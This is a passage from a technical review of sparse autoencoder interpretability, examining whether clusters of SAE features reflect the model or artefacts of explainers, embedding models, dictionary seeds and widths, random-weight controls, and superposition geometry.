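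Vague descriptions give a clustering method little information. According to Neuronpedia, GPT-3.5 Turbo described feature 7102 at layer 6 of GPT2-Small as "phrases or words related to existing things or concepts". This might be a garbled description of the word "existing", because the next tokens that the feature favours include "arrangements", "liabilities" and "tenant", which often follow that word. However, the feature fires on about one token in 75, far more often than "existing" alone could explain. Its description could apply to almost anything, so a method that assigns every feature to a cluster will probably group it with other vaguely described features, whose only common property may be that the explainer described them badly.

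### What the explainer sees and looks for

An explainer usually sees only passages that activate a feature strongly, although weaker activations can have a different pattern. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested this with sets of five passages that all activated the same feature, four from the strongest tenth of activations and one from the weakest. Llama 3.1 70B picked out the weak one 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Two features could therefore share a cluster because their strongest activations are similar, even if most of their activations aren't.

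A single description can also leave out one of a feature's triggers. In another ConceptViz demonstration, a feature described as "references to plants and plant-related topics" was near environmental features on the map, but it also fired strongly on "plant" in the sense of a factory. The feature seems to respond to the word as well as to the subject, so it could reasonably belong with either environmental features or features for single words, but the map gives it only one position.

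Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, test several explanations of each feature to look for triggers that a single explanation could miss. GPT-5 reads the ten passages that activate the feature most strongly and proposes four hypotheses. It then writes new sentences to test them, measures how strongly the feature fires, and accepts, rejects or revises each hypothesis. For one feature at layer 3 of Qwen3-4B, this process produced two descriptions: the word "amnesty", and words such as "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong". No single topic covers these words. An explainer limited to one description might mention only "amnesty" and put the feature in a legal or political cluster.

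The explainer's instructions can influence which kinds of cluster appear. SAGE instructs GPT-5 to look for linguistic patterns, such as "suffixes, prefixes, word types", and for "topics, domains, concepts". It also recommends wording such as "English -tion suffixes" over "English words". Researchers who later cluster the explanations might find suffix, prefix and topic families very similar to these categories. The prompt makes GPT-5 more likely to choose a suffix description when several descriptions fit the same passages, so a large suffix cluster could partly reflect the prompt. The suffix descriptions can still be correct, and SAGE tests its hypotheses on new text.

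The vision study shows that an explanation can depend heavily on how the examples are presented. Ferrando and colleagues examined 300 features for which the usual method and steering gave explanations of very different quality. For one feature, the usual method gave "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering gave "Dense cluster of thin, intertwining branches with small, dark berries". The first explanation would group the feature with animals and the second with trees. Animals often appear in front of branches, so an explainer can describe the animal when the feature responds to the branches behind it.

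In InternVL3-14B, another vision-language model, the usual method, which adds a heatmap showing where the feature fired, changed 125 of the 300 explanations (42%) from background to animal. When the researchers instead covered everything outside the active region, only 19 (6%) changed this way. These rates don't apply to a typical feature, because the study selected the cases in which the methods differed most. But the same explainer can move features between two major clusters depending on whether the images show the surrounding context.

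### Similarity according to the embedding model

Even if every explanation is accurate, the embedding model still determines which ones are close together, and it has no access to the features themselves. ConceptViz uses a model from OpenAI, the vision map uses the open model all-mpnet-base-v2, and He and colleagues use Qwen3-Embedding-4B.

Features can have similar descriptions without being related. Han and colleagues describe one feature in Qwen3-4B as a detector for the "can't" contraction suffix, another at a different layer of the same model as a detector for the "-ational" suffix, and a feature in Gemma-2-2b as a detector for word pieces ending in "m". An embedding model may well put these descriptions close together because they use similar grammatical terms. But the features come from separate dictionaries, and one belongs to a different model, so they can't form a family in any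 single dictionary. If all three came from one dictionary, their descriptions would be just as similar, but that still wouldn't show that the features were related.

Paulo and Belrose give some indirect evidence that a small embedding model can miss what matters about a feature. They embedded passages instead of explanations, using a model with 22 million parameters, and measured whether passages that activated a feature were closer to one another than to other passages. The results were close to chance except for the strongest activations. They attribute this to the embedding depending mostly on the whole passage and too little on the highlighted token. This should be less of a problem for explanations, which are shorter and directly describe what the feature responds to. A larger embedding model might also do better.

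### How often explanations are wrong

He and colleagues measured explanation errors by asking a language model to write ten new sentences from each explanation. A sentence succeeded if it made the feature fire at more than half its highest recorded strength. The table shows the success rate for 300 features per layer.

| Model and layer | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
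| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 21% | 40% | 39% | 46% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 28% | 49% | 49% | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 34% | 56% | 54% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 25 | 28% | 50% | 47% | 52% |
| Gemma-2-27B, layer 10 | 38% | 44% | 35% | 54% |
| Gemma-2-27B, layer 22 | 16% | 19% | 19% | 27% |

A correct explanation might still fail if the sentences written from it activate the feature too weakly to reach the threshold. An easier test checks whether five sentences that should trigger the feature activate it more, on average, than five neutral ones. At layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o-mini's explanations passed this test for only 49% of features, and GPT-5's for 63%. GPT-4o-mini's low pass rate is a serious problem for ConceptViz, which relies on that model's explanations, although it uses them for a different language model.

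Some of these explanations are much too broad. GPT-4o-mini described one Gemma-2-9B feature as "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions", but a test sentence about web development didn't activate it at all. SAEExplainer described the same feature in terms of the programming language Dart, and a sentence based on that description activated it strongly. The broad description would put the feature in a programming cluster, which is correct but gives little information about its role.

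Other explanations look precise but are false. GPT-5 described a feature in Llama-3.1-8B as "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s.'" A sentence with several such verbs did not activate the feature. SAEExplainer's description refers to film titles containing the word "Hates", and a sentence listing such titles activated the feature strongly. "Hates" is a verb ending in "-s", so GPT-5 probably generalised from the grammar of that one word. A map based on explanations could wrongly group this feature with features for suffixes.

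Testing explanations can remove some of these errors. In the SAGE study, both SAGE and the standard method used GPT-5 and the same passages, those that most strongly activated each feature, so the main difference was the testing. Averaged over four layers in each of three models, the share of new sentences that activated the feature was 59% with SAGE and 30% with the standard method. The study covered only ten features per layer, so the results for individual layers are uncertain. SAGE narrowed one description from English negative contractions to "can't" alone, because "won't" and "don't" did not activate the feature.

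SAEExplainer (He and colleagues) takes a feature's decoder direction as its input instead of passages. It was first trained to reproduce Neuronpedia explanations, then rewarded for explanations that led to text that strongly activated the feature. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) also trained a language model to explain features from their directions, and found that it worked for features and dictionaries it hadn't encountered in training. These methods avoid having to choose passages. But similar directions are likely to lead to similar explanations, so clusters of these explanations aren't independent of clusters based on direction.

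In tests with different training settings, He and colleagues found a trade-off between rewarding text that strongly activates a feature and capturing the feature's broader meaning. An explainer that favours exact trigger words may describe individual features more accurately but make a topic family harder to recognise.

### Changing the explainer

Researchers could measure how much clusters depend on the explainer by changing only the explainer and keeping the model, the dictionary and the list of features the same. They would embed and cluster both sets of explanations in the same way, then calculate the adjusted mutual information (AMI) between the two partitions.

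| What changes | What low agreement would suggest |
|---|---|
| Nothing except a second run of the same explainer | The clusters depend on random variation in the explanations |
| The sample of passages | The clusters depend on which examples the explainer sees |
| The explainer or its prompt | The clusters depend on the explainer's habits or instructions |
| The embedding model | The clusters depend on that model's measure of similarity |

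An AMI between two explainers is hard to interpret without a second run of the same explainer, which shows how much agreement is possible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two runs of GPT-5 give partitions with an AMI of 0.6, while GPT-5 and Claude give partitions with an AMI of 0.55. Changing the explainer then makes little difference beyond the variation between runs. If the second figure were 0.2, most of the agreement would depend on using the same explainer.

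High agreement between two explainers wouldn't prove them right, because both can make the same mistake. If both are given only the five images that activate a feature most strongly, both may describe the bird instead of the branch. It would therefore help to compare explainers that use different evidence, such as passages, decoder directions and the effects of steering. Ferrando and colleagues found that explanations from images tended to score better when they were similar to explanations from steering, so agreement between such different methods appears to be a sign of quality.

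The next step would be to compare the explanation clusters with clusters based on activations and on directions. Low agreement would be less informative here, since features for Monday and Tuesday can have similar explanations without ever firing on the same token. But if a family of features appears in the explanation clusters from every explainer and also in the direction clusters, the explainer is unlikely to have created it. Researchers would need to check each family separately, because a single AMI score covers the whole dictionary.

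No published study appears to have compared complete partitions in this way, but He and colleagues made a similar comparison using pairs of features. They took 2,000 features from layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B and selected the 10% of pairs whose directions had the lowest cosine similarity. They then measured what share of these pairs were also among the 10% of all pairs with the most similar explanations. If explanations and directions were unrelated, the share would be 10%. It was 15.9% with GPT-4o-mini as the explainer, 6.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.7% with SAEExplainer.

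Some similar explanations for features with distant directions may be correct, because the directions for alternatives such as Monday and Thursday can be far apart. But this can't explain the differences between explainers, because all three described the same features. About 200,000 pairs count as similar under each explainer, and at least 18,000 of those under GPT-4o-mini no longer did under Claude. The true number could be much higher, since the study reports only pairs with distant directions. SAEExplainer's low figure is less surprising, because that explainer has access to the directions.

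Changes in the similarity between pairs of features don't translate directly into changes in clusters. A large programming cluster could survive even if many of the similarities between its features changed, while a family of five suffix features could disappear if one or two of them got new descriptions. But the results make it unsafe to assume that a partition would stay the same with another explainer.

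Van der Ben and colleagues also replaced the explainer, using Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini, but measured scores instead of clusters. Stable differences between features accounted for 75% to 85% of the variation in detection scores, but only 44% to 57% of the variation in simulation scores. The explanations remained similar in wording, so clusters might be fairly stable, but only if each feature's two explanations are closer to each other than to explanations of other features. High similarity doesn't guarantee this when most explanations use the same stock phrases.

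The full test is affordable. A second set of explanations for a dictionary of 16,384 features would cost about $3 at the price Paulo, Mallen and colleagues reported for their pipeline. A stronger explainer would cost more, but a sample of a few thousand features would be enough to measure agreement between large clusters.

### What accurate explanations can show

An explanation that predicts when a feature fires on new text must contain real information about that feature, which is the best reply to the concern that explainers simply invent meanings. In the SAGE study, predictions from the standard explanations had an average correlation of 0.64 with actual activations on passages the explainer hadn't seen, and predictions from the tested explanations reached 0.71. Clustering such explanations can therefore group features that respond to similar text.

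Explanations can also contain information that the explainer wasn't trying to provide. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), GPT-5 received only short explanations of features and had to identify which features tend to reappear in retrained dictionaries. After seeing 100 examples, it classified 88 of 100 new features correctly, compared with 50 for guessing. GPT-5 summarised the difference as one between the surface form of words and more structural patterns. This result would be unlikely if the explanations contained only the explainer's habits.

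But a good score isn't always evidence of a good explanation. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing tests on Neuronpedia, in which a language model predicts whether a feature fires on marked tokens. Each test had 20 activating passages and five others. In the activating passages, the feature always fired most strongly on the ninth of 17 tokens. Answering "yes" whenever the ninth token was marked beat the language models' predictions without using the explanation. When the passages lacked this clue, a shuffled explanation scored near zero while the real one still helped, so the explanations did contain some information.

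Even a fair prediction test can overrate broad explanations. At layer 23 of Qwen3-4B, the standard explanations in the SAGE study correlated at 0.65 with actual activations, but only 9% of the new sentences based on them activated the features. It is easier to pick out the relevant words in an existing passage than to write a passage that triggers the feature. Detection tests often compare the passages that activate a feature most strongly with random text, so a description such as "programming" could score well for many different code features. Such broad descriptions are the most likely to produce large, vague clusters, and the usual scores may not filter them out.

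Researchers can test whether a feature is recognisable without using descriptions. Paulo and Belrose did this by looking at four passages that activated a feature and one that didn't, and trying to pick the odd one out. They judged 56 features from SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. Their accuracy averaged 65% overall and 78% for the strongest activations, while guessing would give 20%. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same task correlated with the human scores at about 0.85. Most of these features therefore had a pattern that people could recognise without a label.

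A similar test could check a cluster by showing judges one passage from each of four features in the cluster and one from a feature outside it. If they could pick out the outside passage without seeing any explanations, the four features would have something recognisable in common, whatever the explainer had called them. The outside feature should come from a closely related cluster, because computer code is easy to spot among four passages of ordinary prose even if those passages have nothing else in common.

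## Controls: retrained dictionaries and random models

A recognisable pattern in a group of features could come from the model, the dictionary or the text. Controls help separate these sources by changing one and keeping the others fixed. Retraining a dictionary on the same model shows how much a cluster depends on the dictionary. Applying the same method to a model with random weights shows how much of the result depends on what the model learned.

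### The same model with a different random seed

An SAE starts training from random weights determined by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs that differed only in their seeds. Each had 32,768 features and learned from the activations of Pythia-160M's sixth feed-forward block on the same 8 billion tokens, in the same order. If SAEs recovered a fixed set of features from the model, the two dictionaries should have been nearly identical.

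Features in different dictionaries have no common numbering, so Paulo and Belrose paired them using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once with the encoder directions and once with the decoder directions. A feature counts as shared if it has the same partner in both pairings and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

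The dictionaries shared only 42% of their features by this definition. Dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. The similarities formed two groups, one high and one low, which means many unshared features had no close counterpart, rather than one just below the cut-off.

Across nine dictionaries trained with different seeds, about 35% of the features in an average dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same independent 42% chance of appearing in each new dictionary, only about 1% would have no counterpart. Some features therefore recur reliably, while others hardly ever do. The features that recurred in all nine tended to be those that fire most often, although some features without counterparts also fired frequently.

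A feature can be meaningful and have a good explanation without reappearing in another dictionary. One unshared feature fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation had a detection score of 0.87. Its partner in the other dictionary, with a cosine similarity of only 0.10, seems to fire on characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose chose this pair to show a strong contrast, and shared features had better explanations on average.

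The overlap also depends on how the SAE is trained. It fell as dictionaries became wider or used more active features per token, and rose with longer training. SAEs with the sparsity penalty described earlier overlapped more than "TopK" SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features for each token. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used this penalty and narrower dictionaries, found that more than 90% of features were shared. Absorption is unlikely to be the main cause of the differences, because it is more common in sparser dictionaries, which overlapped more.

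SAEs trained from the same seed can give results that look more independent than they are. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a large public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. They suspect that this is why another study could match features between neighbouring layers so well. Finding a similar cluster in two Gemma Scope SAEs is therefore weaker evidence than finding it in two SAEs trained from different seeds.

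A cluster is therefore unlikely to keep exactly the same members when the dictionary is retrained. If each feature had an independent 42% chance of being shared between dictionaries, all five members of a cluster would be shared only 1.3% of the time. Members of a real cluster may well recur or disappear together, so this isn't an estimate for any actual cluster, but it shows why requiring every member to reappear would be too strict a test.

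### What a wider dictionary adds

A wider dictionary can include things that the narrower one left out, or it can split existing features into more specific ones, as with the base64 features. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask tried to measure how much of each happens. They trained eight dictionaries on layer 8 of GPT-2, with widths from 768 to 98,304, and compared each feature in a wider dictionary with its nearest neighbour in a narrower one.

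They called a feature "novel" if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or less with every direction in the narrower dictionary. The others, which they called "reconstruction features", were close copies or finer versions of features already in the narrower dictionary. Overall, about 35% of features in the wider dictionaries were novel. In the pair they examined most closely, with 768 and 1,536 features, 657 of the wider dictionary's features (43%) were novel.

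For example, both dictionaries had a feature for the word "with", and their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.99. The wider dictionary also had a feature for "make sure", but the most similar feature in the narrower one had a cosine similarity of only 0.35. When the "make sure" feature was active, the narrower dictionary's reconstruction error increased by 0.59, about twice the increase for the wider dictionary.

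To check that the novel features contained new information, Bussmann and Leask added the wider dictionary's features to the narrower dictionary one at a time.

| Effect on the narrower dictionary's error | Novel features | Reconstruction features |
|---|---|---|
| Error fell | 628 | 281 |
| Error rose | 29 | 598 |

Nearly all the novel features reduced the error when added to the dictionary. Most of the other features increased it, because the dictionary already represented the same information and now counted it twice. But about a third of these other features also reduced the error, so the division isn't clean, and Bussmann and Leask describe the 0.7 threshold as somewhat arbitrary. Differences between seeds could in principle also make features look novel, but earlier studies found high overlap between similar GPT-2 dictionaries, which suggests that width was the more important cause here.

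Wider dictionaries for a larger model seem to behave similarly. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 32,000 and 128,000 features for every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They report that feature splitting allows new features to emerge.

Feature splitting can create clusters by itself. Suppose two specific features each have a cosine similarity of 0.7 with the general feature they replace, and are otherwise unrelated. Their similarity to each other will be 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, which is very high for two directions in GPT-2's 768-dimensional activation space. A method that compares directions would probably group them, even though a narrower dictionary has one feature in their place. The number of features in such a cluster therefore depends more on the dictionary's width than on the model.

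In comments on their study, Bussmann and Leask report that a single weekday feature in the 768-feature dictionary splits into features for separate days in the 49,152-feature dictionary. The general feature's direction is close to the average of the individual days' directions. Other features fire on several days, so the split doesn't simply replace one feature with seven.

This case suggests that a family of features can persist across dictionary widths even when its individual members do not. At one width there is a weekday feature, and at another there is a weekday cluster in roughly the same place. This also suggests another way to interpret Clarke and colleagues' finding that groups shrink as dictionaries widen. A group can disappear from one method's results because its members no longer fire together, even though their directions still lie around the same point.

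### Changing the text around a word

The set of active features can also change while the dictionary stays the same. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) took sentences such as "This is a shovel", added up to five adjectives before the noun, and compared the features active on the noun. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so one might expect the original features to stay active alongside some new ones.

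When adjectives were added, 20% to 60% of the original features typically became inactive. The loss increased with the number of adjectives, though more slowly after the second, and was often greater in later layers. The pattern was broadly similar across models from GPT-2 Small to Gemma 3 27B and across several types of SAE. Some loss is unavoidable in SAEs that allow a fixed number of active features, because a new feature can become active only if another stops. But the loss also occurred in SAEs without this limit.

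SAEs can avoid such losses in a simpler setting. Bolik and colleagues created artificial activations by adding known directions together, then trained SAEs on them. When two of these directions were present, the active features mostly matched the combined set of features that each direction activated alone. Match scores were usually between 0.8 and 1, at least when the dictionary was wide enough.

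The losses in real models probably have several causes. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost features had been active at an earlier layer, usually on the noun itself. Where they had disappeared, most were close to their firing threshold rather than strongly suppressed. Absorption might explain part of the loss, since a feature for yellow tools could replace one for tools in general, but SAEs designed to reduce absorption showed similar losses. Bolik and colleagues also think interference between directions is too small to explain the results alone.

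Some of the losses may be correct. In "This is a shovel", a feature could be active because the noun comes directly after "a", and it should stop firing when "yellow" comes between them. The model may also predict different words after "yellow shovel" than after "shovel". The overall loss rate includes both these correct changes and the SAE's failures, so it is an upper limit on the rate at which the SAE wrongly drops features.

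Despite these changes, the set of active features can still identify similar texts. Bolik and colleagues took 30,000 short passages and compared every pair by how many active features their best-matching tokens had in common. They collected the passages most similar to a chosen example. One group was about political conferences, and another consisted of pages that list the meanings of a name. Every passage in the second group contained "may refer to", but the strongest matches were between the names, even though each name was different.

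These clusters show that a group of passages can be recognisable without every passage activating the same features. They don't show that features form families, because they group text rather than features. When Bolik and colleagues used the feature sets to sort words such as "hawk" and "penguin", the best AMI with human categories for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.30, compared with 0.43 for the original activations. The feature sets did slightly better than the activations in some Gemma 3 models.

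### Whether a family can survive without its members

A family could persist even if none of its features did. Suppose a model represents something as a position in a plane. Because feature strengths can't be negative, a dictionary needs at least three directions to rebuild every position. One dictionary might learn three directions spaced 120 degrees apart, while another learns the same three rotated by 60 degrees. Every direction in the second dictionary then has a cosine similarity of at most 0.5 with any direction in the first, so none would count as shared, even though both dictionaries represent the same plane.

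With more features, the same threshold can be too lenient. If one dictionary has a feature for each day of the week, evenly spaced around a circle, and a second dictionary rotates these seven directions by half a step, each feature has a similarity of 0.90 with its nearest counterpart. All seven could then count as shared, even though the second dictionary's features point halfway between neighbouring days. Matching individual features can therefore underestimate or overestimate how well a retrained dictionary reproduces a family.

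A study of retrained dictionaries would need to match whole groups of features. Researchers could cluster two dictionaries separately, pair the clusters that fire on the same tokens, and compare the pairs with random groups of the same size and frequency. They could also check whether the paired clusters span the same part of activation space. AMI alone would not work, because it compares two ways of sorting the same items and the dictionaries share only some of their features. Limiting it to the shared features would leave out 58% of the Pythia dictionary and favour the features that fire most often.

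Neither Paulo and Belrose nor Bussmann and Leask measured how often families survive in this sense. Bolik and colleagues didn't test whether other features from the same family replaced those lost from a noun. The closest evidence is a single case, O'Neill and colleagues' machine-learning family. It partly reappeared in a dictionary trained on another subject, even though the average similarity between its features and their counterparts was below the 0.7 threshold.

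The 2026 paper *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* makes a related claim in its title. A subspace is the set of all points that a group of directions can reach. A reproducible subspace would be good evidence that the features reflect something stable in the activations, but it would not show that any particular way of dividing the subspace into clusters is correct.

### Dictionaries for models with random weights

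Retraining an SAE can't show whether a stable cluster depends on what the model learned, because every new dictionary uses the same trained model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, therefore kept the method and removed the learning. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on five versions of each:

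| Version | What Heap and colleagues changed |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Initial | They used the model's weights from before training |
| Fully random | They replaced every weight with random noise that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights |
| Random except embeddings | They did the same, but kept the trained vectors that represent tokens at the model's input and output |
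| Control | They kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred |

Unlike the other versions, the control gives a word such as "Monday" a different random vector at each occurrence, so an SAE has nothing consistent to learn. In a fully random model, the vector for "Monday" is arbitrary but the same every time, so an SAE can learn a feature for it.

For each SAE, Heap and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B to explain 100 randomly chosen features and tested the explanations by fuzzing. The score is the probability that the scoring model ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across layers, while the control stayed close to 0.5. The low control score makes it unlikely that the scoring model was just using clues in the layout of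 the examples, as can happen in Neuronpedia's tests.

Random models probably do well because random layers can preserve patterns in their input. Suppose that a token's activation is a sum of a few directions:

x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

Wx = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂) + … + zₙ(Wdₙ)

The directions change, but the strengths z stay the same, so the output is as sparse as the input. An SAE could recover the new directions and find features that fire on the same tokens. Real layers aren't purely linear, but in toy experiments Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks can preserve this sparse structure and may increase it. They leave open whether preserving or increasing it matters more in language models.

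The features of trained and random models did differ in one important way. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across different tokens:

H = −Σ pₜ ln pₜ

Here, pₜ is token t's share of the feature's total activation in the passages used to explain it. A feature that fires only on "Monday" has an H of 0, and one that fires equally on the names of all seven days of the week has an H of ln 7, about 1.95. In the trained models, H rose in later layers. In the random models, it was generally lower and didn't show the same rise, so many of their features responded to only one or a few tokens.

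A high H doesn't prove that a feature is abstract, because the control, which has no consistent token features to learn, also had consistently high values. H is most useful alongside an explanation score, because a feature that fires on many different tokens and still has an accurate explanation is less likely to come from a random model.

### What random models imply for clusters

Good explanations are not enough to show that a model learned anything, so neither are clusters built from them. Even in a random model, separate features for "Monday" and "Tuesday" would have similar explanations. They would form a weekday cluster, but the knowledge that these words belong together would come from the explainer and the embedding model.

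The effect on other kinds of cluster should depend on which weights are random. The table below lists predictions based on this reasoning, not experimental results.

| Features grouped by | All weights random | Trained embeddings kept |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Weekday cluster likely | Weekday cluster likely |
| Decoder direction | No weekday cluster expected | Weekday cluster possible |
| Joint firing in long blocks | Code and prose clusters likely | Code and prose clusters likely |

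In a fully random model, the vectors for "Monday" and "Tuesday" have no special relation. If only the layers are randomised, the trained embeddings may place the two words close together, and the random layers can preserve some of that similarity. Groups of features that fire together in long blocks of text depend even less on the model, because code and prose use different words.

A random model might reproduce part of the link that Li and colleagues found between features firing together and pointing in similar directions. Attention with random weights still mixes information from earlier tokens, so it could produce the roughly constant difference between code and prose described earlier. Running Li and colleagues' analysis on a random model would test this.

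Suffix and prefix clusters are especially prone to this problem. If a model's tokenizer produces the token "en", even a random model can have a feature for it, and an explainer may call it a suffix. A general "starts with S" feature is harder to get from a fully random model, because it has to fire on many tokens whose vectors are unrelated. Topic features that stay active on words such as "the" are also less likely to appear, because the random models' features often responded to only a few tokens.

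Heap and colleagues' main results concern single features and overall scores, not clusters. The missing comparison would be to cluster dictionaries from trained and random versions of the same model, using the same text, explainer and settings. If both versions produced similar suffix families, the families would be weak evidence of learning. If only the trained model produced a family that remained stable across seeds, neither the text nor the choice of dictionary would be enough to explain it.

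The random-model result is also limited because Heap and colleagues tested only the Pythia family and used one main explainer. They conclude that average scores can fail to distinguish trained models from random ones, and explicitly don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models. The gap in scores was larger in small models such as Pythia-70M, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that explanation scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

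Heap and colleagues cite a contrasting study of chess models, in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. They suggest that language is unusual because many meaningful concepts correspond to rare words. A chess concept such as a fork, in which one piece attacks two others, depends on the arrangement of several pieces, so a feature that recognises a single input token cannot capture it.

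### Clusters found without a dictionary

Another check is to look for structure in the model without an SAE. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) grouped 780,000 tokens, each with its preceding text, by how Pythia-14M's components respond to them. The tokens came in equal numbers from 13 types of text, including code, court opinions and mathematics problems.

The method makes many small changes to the model's weights, favouring changes that keep its predictions accurate. For a component C, such as an attention head, and a token y after the text x, it then calculates

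χ = −Cov[φ, ℓ(x, y) − L]

Here, φ is the change in the model's average loss when only C's weights vary, ℓ(x, y) is the loss on this token, and L is the average loss. The susceptibility χ shows whether changes to C affect this prediction differently from predictions in general. Pythia-14M has 32 components in this analysis, so each token gets a list of 32 numbers. Tokens with similar lists are likely to depend on the same components in similar ways.

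Gordon and colleagues linked each token to its 45 nearest neighbours and searched for groups with few links to the rest of the graph. The measure, called conductance, is

total weight of links leaving the group / total weight of links attached to its members

A low value means that most links stay inside the group. The search found 510 clusters averaging 976 tokens each, which together contained about 64% of the tokens. Many of the other tokens lay in a dense central region without clear borders.

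The clusters often reflect how a token is used, not just which token it is. An asterisk used for multiplication is in a different cluster from one used for formatting, and opening and closing quotation marks are also separate. Conversely, one cluster contains "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject, and another contains different variable names after a multiplication sign. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the labels after the clustering, so it did not affect which tokens were grouped together.

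Gordon and colleagues then compared the clusters with SAE features. No suitable dictionaries were available for Pythia-14M, so they used dictionaries from three layers of Pythia-70M, each with 32,768 features. For up to 30 examples from each cluster, they checked whether a feature was unusually active on the example's token compared with the surrounding text. A feature matched the cluster if it was unusually active in at least 80% of the examples. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) had a match.

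Most of the matching features were unusually active in less than 5% of examples from other, randomly chosen clusters. That rules out features that fire on almost everything, but not features that are less specific than the cluster. For example, one feature matched a cluster of opening parentheses after function names in algebra problems. A feature for every opening parenthesis could also pass this test, because few of the randomly chosen clusters would contain parentheses. A stricter test would compare the cluster with opening parentheses used in other ways.

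The match is also between a cluster of tokens and a single feature, not between two sets of clusters, so it doesn't show that the features form families. It does support the idea that some SAE features correspond to patterns the model responds to, since the two methods use different information and different models. But the models were trained on the same text, so the text could be the source of a pattern that both methods find.

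The other 251 clusters could be more informative about families. If a dictionary has separate features for "to", "on", "by" and "in", no single one will fire on 80% of a cluster of prepositions, even if the four together cover all of it. The cluster would then count as unmatched because it corresponds to several features. Gordon and colleagues similarly caution against reading too much into the match rate, because several features usually fire on the same token, whereas their method gives each token at most one cluster.

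The clusters don't seem to be specific to one small model. When Gordon and colleagues measured the same groups of tokens in five larger Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters, the groups still had far fewer outside links than random sets. But new searches in those models found only 241 to 358 clusters. This could be because the measurements are noisier in larger models, or because those models respond to more patterns at once and the clusters' borders are less clear.

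Gordon and colleagues also repeated the analysis with random changes to the weights, without favouring those that kept predictions accurate. This still produced 288 clusters, but they were smaller and contained less varied tokens, and opening and closing quotation marks no longer formed separate groups. These changes were still centred on the trained weights, so the result doesn't show how many clusters would appear in a model that had learned nothing.

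## Theory and geometry: why related features point in similar directions

In real dictionaries of learned features, those for Arabic script lie close together, as do those for places around San Francisco. If a model has more features than dimensions, some of their directions have to overlap, but lack of room alone doesn't explain why features with related meanings overlap. The simplest theory of superposition, in which all overlap is harmful, predicts instead that features will spread as far apart as they can.

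### What simple superposition leaves out

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied small networks that compress a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. When the features were equally important, equally rare and independent, their directions pointed to the widely spaced corners of regular shapes. The networks had in effect solved a version of the Thomson problem, which is to find how electrons on a sphere settle when they all repel one another.

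The formula for rebuilding a feature shows why. If feature i has value vᵢ and direction wᵢ, the network's output for it is

max(0, ‖wᵢ‖²vᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)vⱼ + bᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the other features. The first term is the signal and the sum is interference. If the features are independent, the interference contains no information about feature i. Training therefore keeps the dot products small, and a negative bᵢ removes most of the interference that remains.

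When features were less uniform, some correlated features merged into one, and features that exclude each other tended to share a small subspace. Mutual exclusion could explain why Monday and Tuesday lie in the same plane, but not why the days in that plane are in calendar order.

In Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024), Jake Mendel argues that explaining such order requires a theory beyond the superposition hypothesis. He imagines a perfect dictionary with an accurate description of every feature. Someone with only these descriptions could build a copy of the activation space in which the same features fire on the same text, but would have to choose the features' directions arbitrarily. Mendel claims that this copy would contain less information than the original and be less useful to a model. Providing the decoder matrix as well would specify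 the original directions without explaining why the features have them.

His evidence is the weekday circle, feature splitting and the rich structure of feature maps. He writes that if superposition alone explained the geometry, such a map should be "a random mess". Scherlis, who reviewed the argument, adds that the cosines between directions are meaningful, which they shouldn't be if directions overlap only for lack of space.

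This is a strong argument against arbitrary placement, but a weaker one against a version of superposition that accounts for correlations between features. Mendel considers that version and still thinks it doesn't explain the weekday circle, but Karkada and colleagues later found that word co-occurrence is enough to arrange the months in order.

Whether the copy would be less useful depends on what later layers compute. Suppose a layer detects weekdays with a single weight vector that must output 1 for each of the seven days. If the days' directions are perpendicular unit vectors, the weight vector needs a length of √7, or about 2.6. If the directions share a component that makes up half of each one's squared length, and are otherwise perpendicular, a length of about 1.3 is enough. The shorter vector would also pick up less interference from unrelated features. This calculation shows a possible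 benefit of similar directions, but it isn't evidence that models use it.

Mendel also warns against treating clusters as the underlying structure. In a space where distance reflects meaning, a sentence about blue boats would be near sentences about other blue things and sentences about other boats. A clustering method could find both groups, even if the space contained no separate unit for either.

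### Overlap that the data make cheap

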